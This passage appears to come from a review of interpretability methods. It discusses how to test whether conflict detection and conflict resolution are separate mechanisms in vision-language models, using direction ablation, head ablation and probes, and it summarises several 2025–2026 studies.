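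In text-only models too, the direction that detects a problem can be a poor way to control the response. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about invented places and people. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly (AUC 1.000), yet the model often made up an answer. One direction that detected invented names was at about 83° to the direction that produced refusals. Adding another detection direction, derived from the activations themselves, made the model fabricate more. The researchers caution that the angle does not predict whether steering will work. An unknown name is not a conflict between sources, so this is only an analogy for conflicts between image and text.

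### Removing the signal, then the heads that choose

To determine whether detection and resolution are separate mechanisms, researchers need to intervene on each in turn and measure the effect on both. Neuropsychologists use the same logic when one patient has lost only the first of two abilities and another only the second, a pattern called a double dissociation.

The first half of the experiment removes the conflict signal. If v is a vector of length 1 in the direction that separates conflicting from agreeing inputs, the researcher changes every activation by

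h → h − (v · h)v

which leaves no component along v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this to all 80 layers of a language model, because later layers can otherwise write the component back. In that case, it cut the number of derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction hardly changed either number.

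The original conflict probe cannot confirm that the signal is gone. If it reads along v, removing v makes its score constant, even if the same information remains in another direction. This is a realistic worry because two of the directions that separated real from invented names in the study by Galeone and colleagues were almost perpendicular. The researcher therefore has to train a new probe after each removal and keep removing directions until the new probe finds no conflict signal. On balanced data, this means an accuracy of at most 75%, which a probe can reach from the two colours alone. Other probes should confirm that both colours are still readable, because otherwise any change in the answer could come from lost evidence.

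The second half removes the choosing heads and measures the same outcomes. Only probes above the removed heads are informative. Removing a head in layer 19 cannot affect an activation in layer 10, so a probe at layer 10 would give the same score under every hypothesis. Removing random heads from the same layers would show how much of any drop comes from general damage.

The main hypotheses predict these results:

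| Hypothesis | Signal removed: probe | Signal removed: choice | Heads removed: probe | Heads removed: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate and parallel | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Detection feeds the choice | Falls | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| One shared process | Falls | Changes | Falls | Changes |
| Signal is a by-product of choosing | Falls | Unchanged | Falls | Changes |

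Researchers should count changes in whether the model follows the image or the caption example by example. If removing the signal moved 10% of answers from the image to the caption and another 10% from the caption to the image, the overall share of caption answers would stay the same.

Only the first row is a double dissociation. If the choice depends on the detected conflict, the pipeline on the poster predicts the second row. A double dissociation would therefore support separate mechanisms but count against that version of the pipeline. The first row would also fit a signal that the network computes as a side effect and never uses. The reporting test suggested earlier could rule this out. If removing the signal makes the model worse at reporting mismatches but doesn't change its choice of colour, the model uses the signal for reporting and not for choosing.

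No study published by early October 2026 appears to have run both halves with both measurements. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) comes closest to the first half. It used the Stroop task, in which the model has to name the ink color of a word that may spell a different color, such as "red" in blue ink. Each picture contained two such words. In InternVL3.5-4B, Hu identified a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that responded to conflict and set them to zero. When the second word's ink and meaning differed, errors on it rose from 17.5% to 59.2% if the first word's ink and meaning matched, and from 2.5% to 20.8% if they differed. Errors hardly changed when the second word's ink and meaning matched.

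The features look like a conflict detector that the choice depends on, but they may instead be what lets the model favour the ink. The control cannot distinguish these possibilities, because when the ink and the word match, a model that can no longer favour the ink still answers correctly by reading the word. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, and after their removal the model sometimes wrote "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests broader damage. Hu did not measure a conflict probe. The ink colour and the word were both in the image, so the experiment did not test a picture against a caption.

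Studies of resolution have mostly recorded only the model's answers. Lietzow and colleagues removed the attention heads behind answers based on the model's prior knowledge, then measured only which colour the model gave. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models, also measured attention inside the model and found that later layers attended less to the conflicting text after the arbitration heads were removed. This could mean that the conflict signal weakened, or only that those layers received less evidence from the text.

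Jiang and colleagues came close to testing whether detection and resolution are separate, because they had both a conflict probe and heads that affect the choice. A probe on the resisting heads detected false premises about objects with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, and probes on the driving heads did about equally well. For false attributes, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.87 for the driving heads and 0.77 to 0.89 for the resisting heads. Heads that influence the choice therefore carry much of the conflict signal, which is hard to reconcile with fully separate mechanisms, although these heads may only pass on what earlier layers computed. The researchers read conflict from the resisting heads so that removing the driving heads would not disturb the detector, but they did not retest the probe afterwards.
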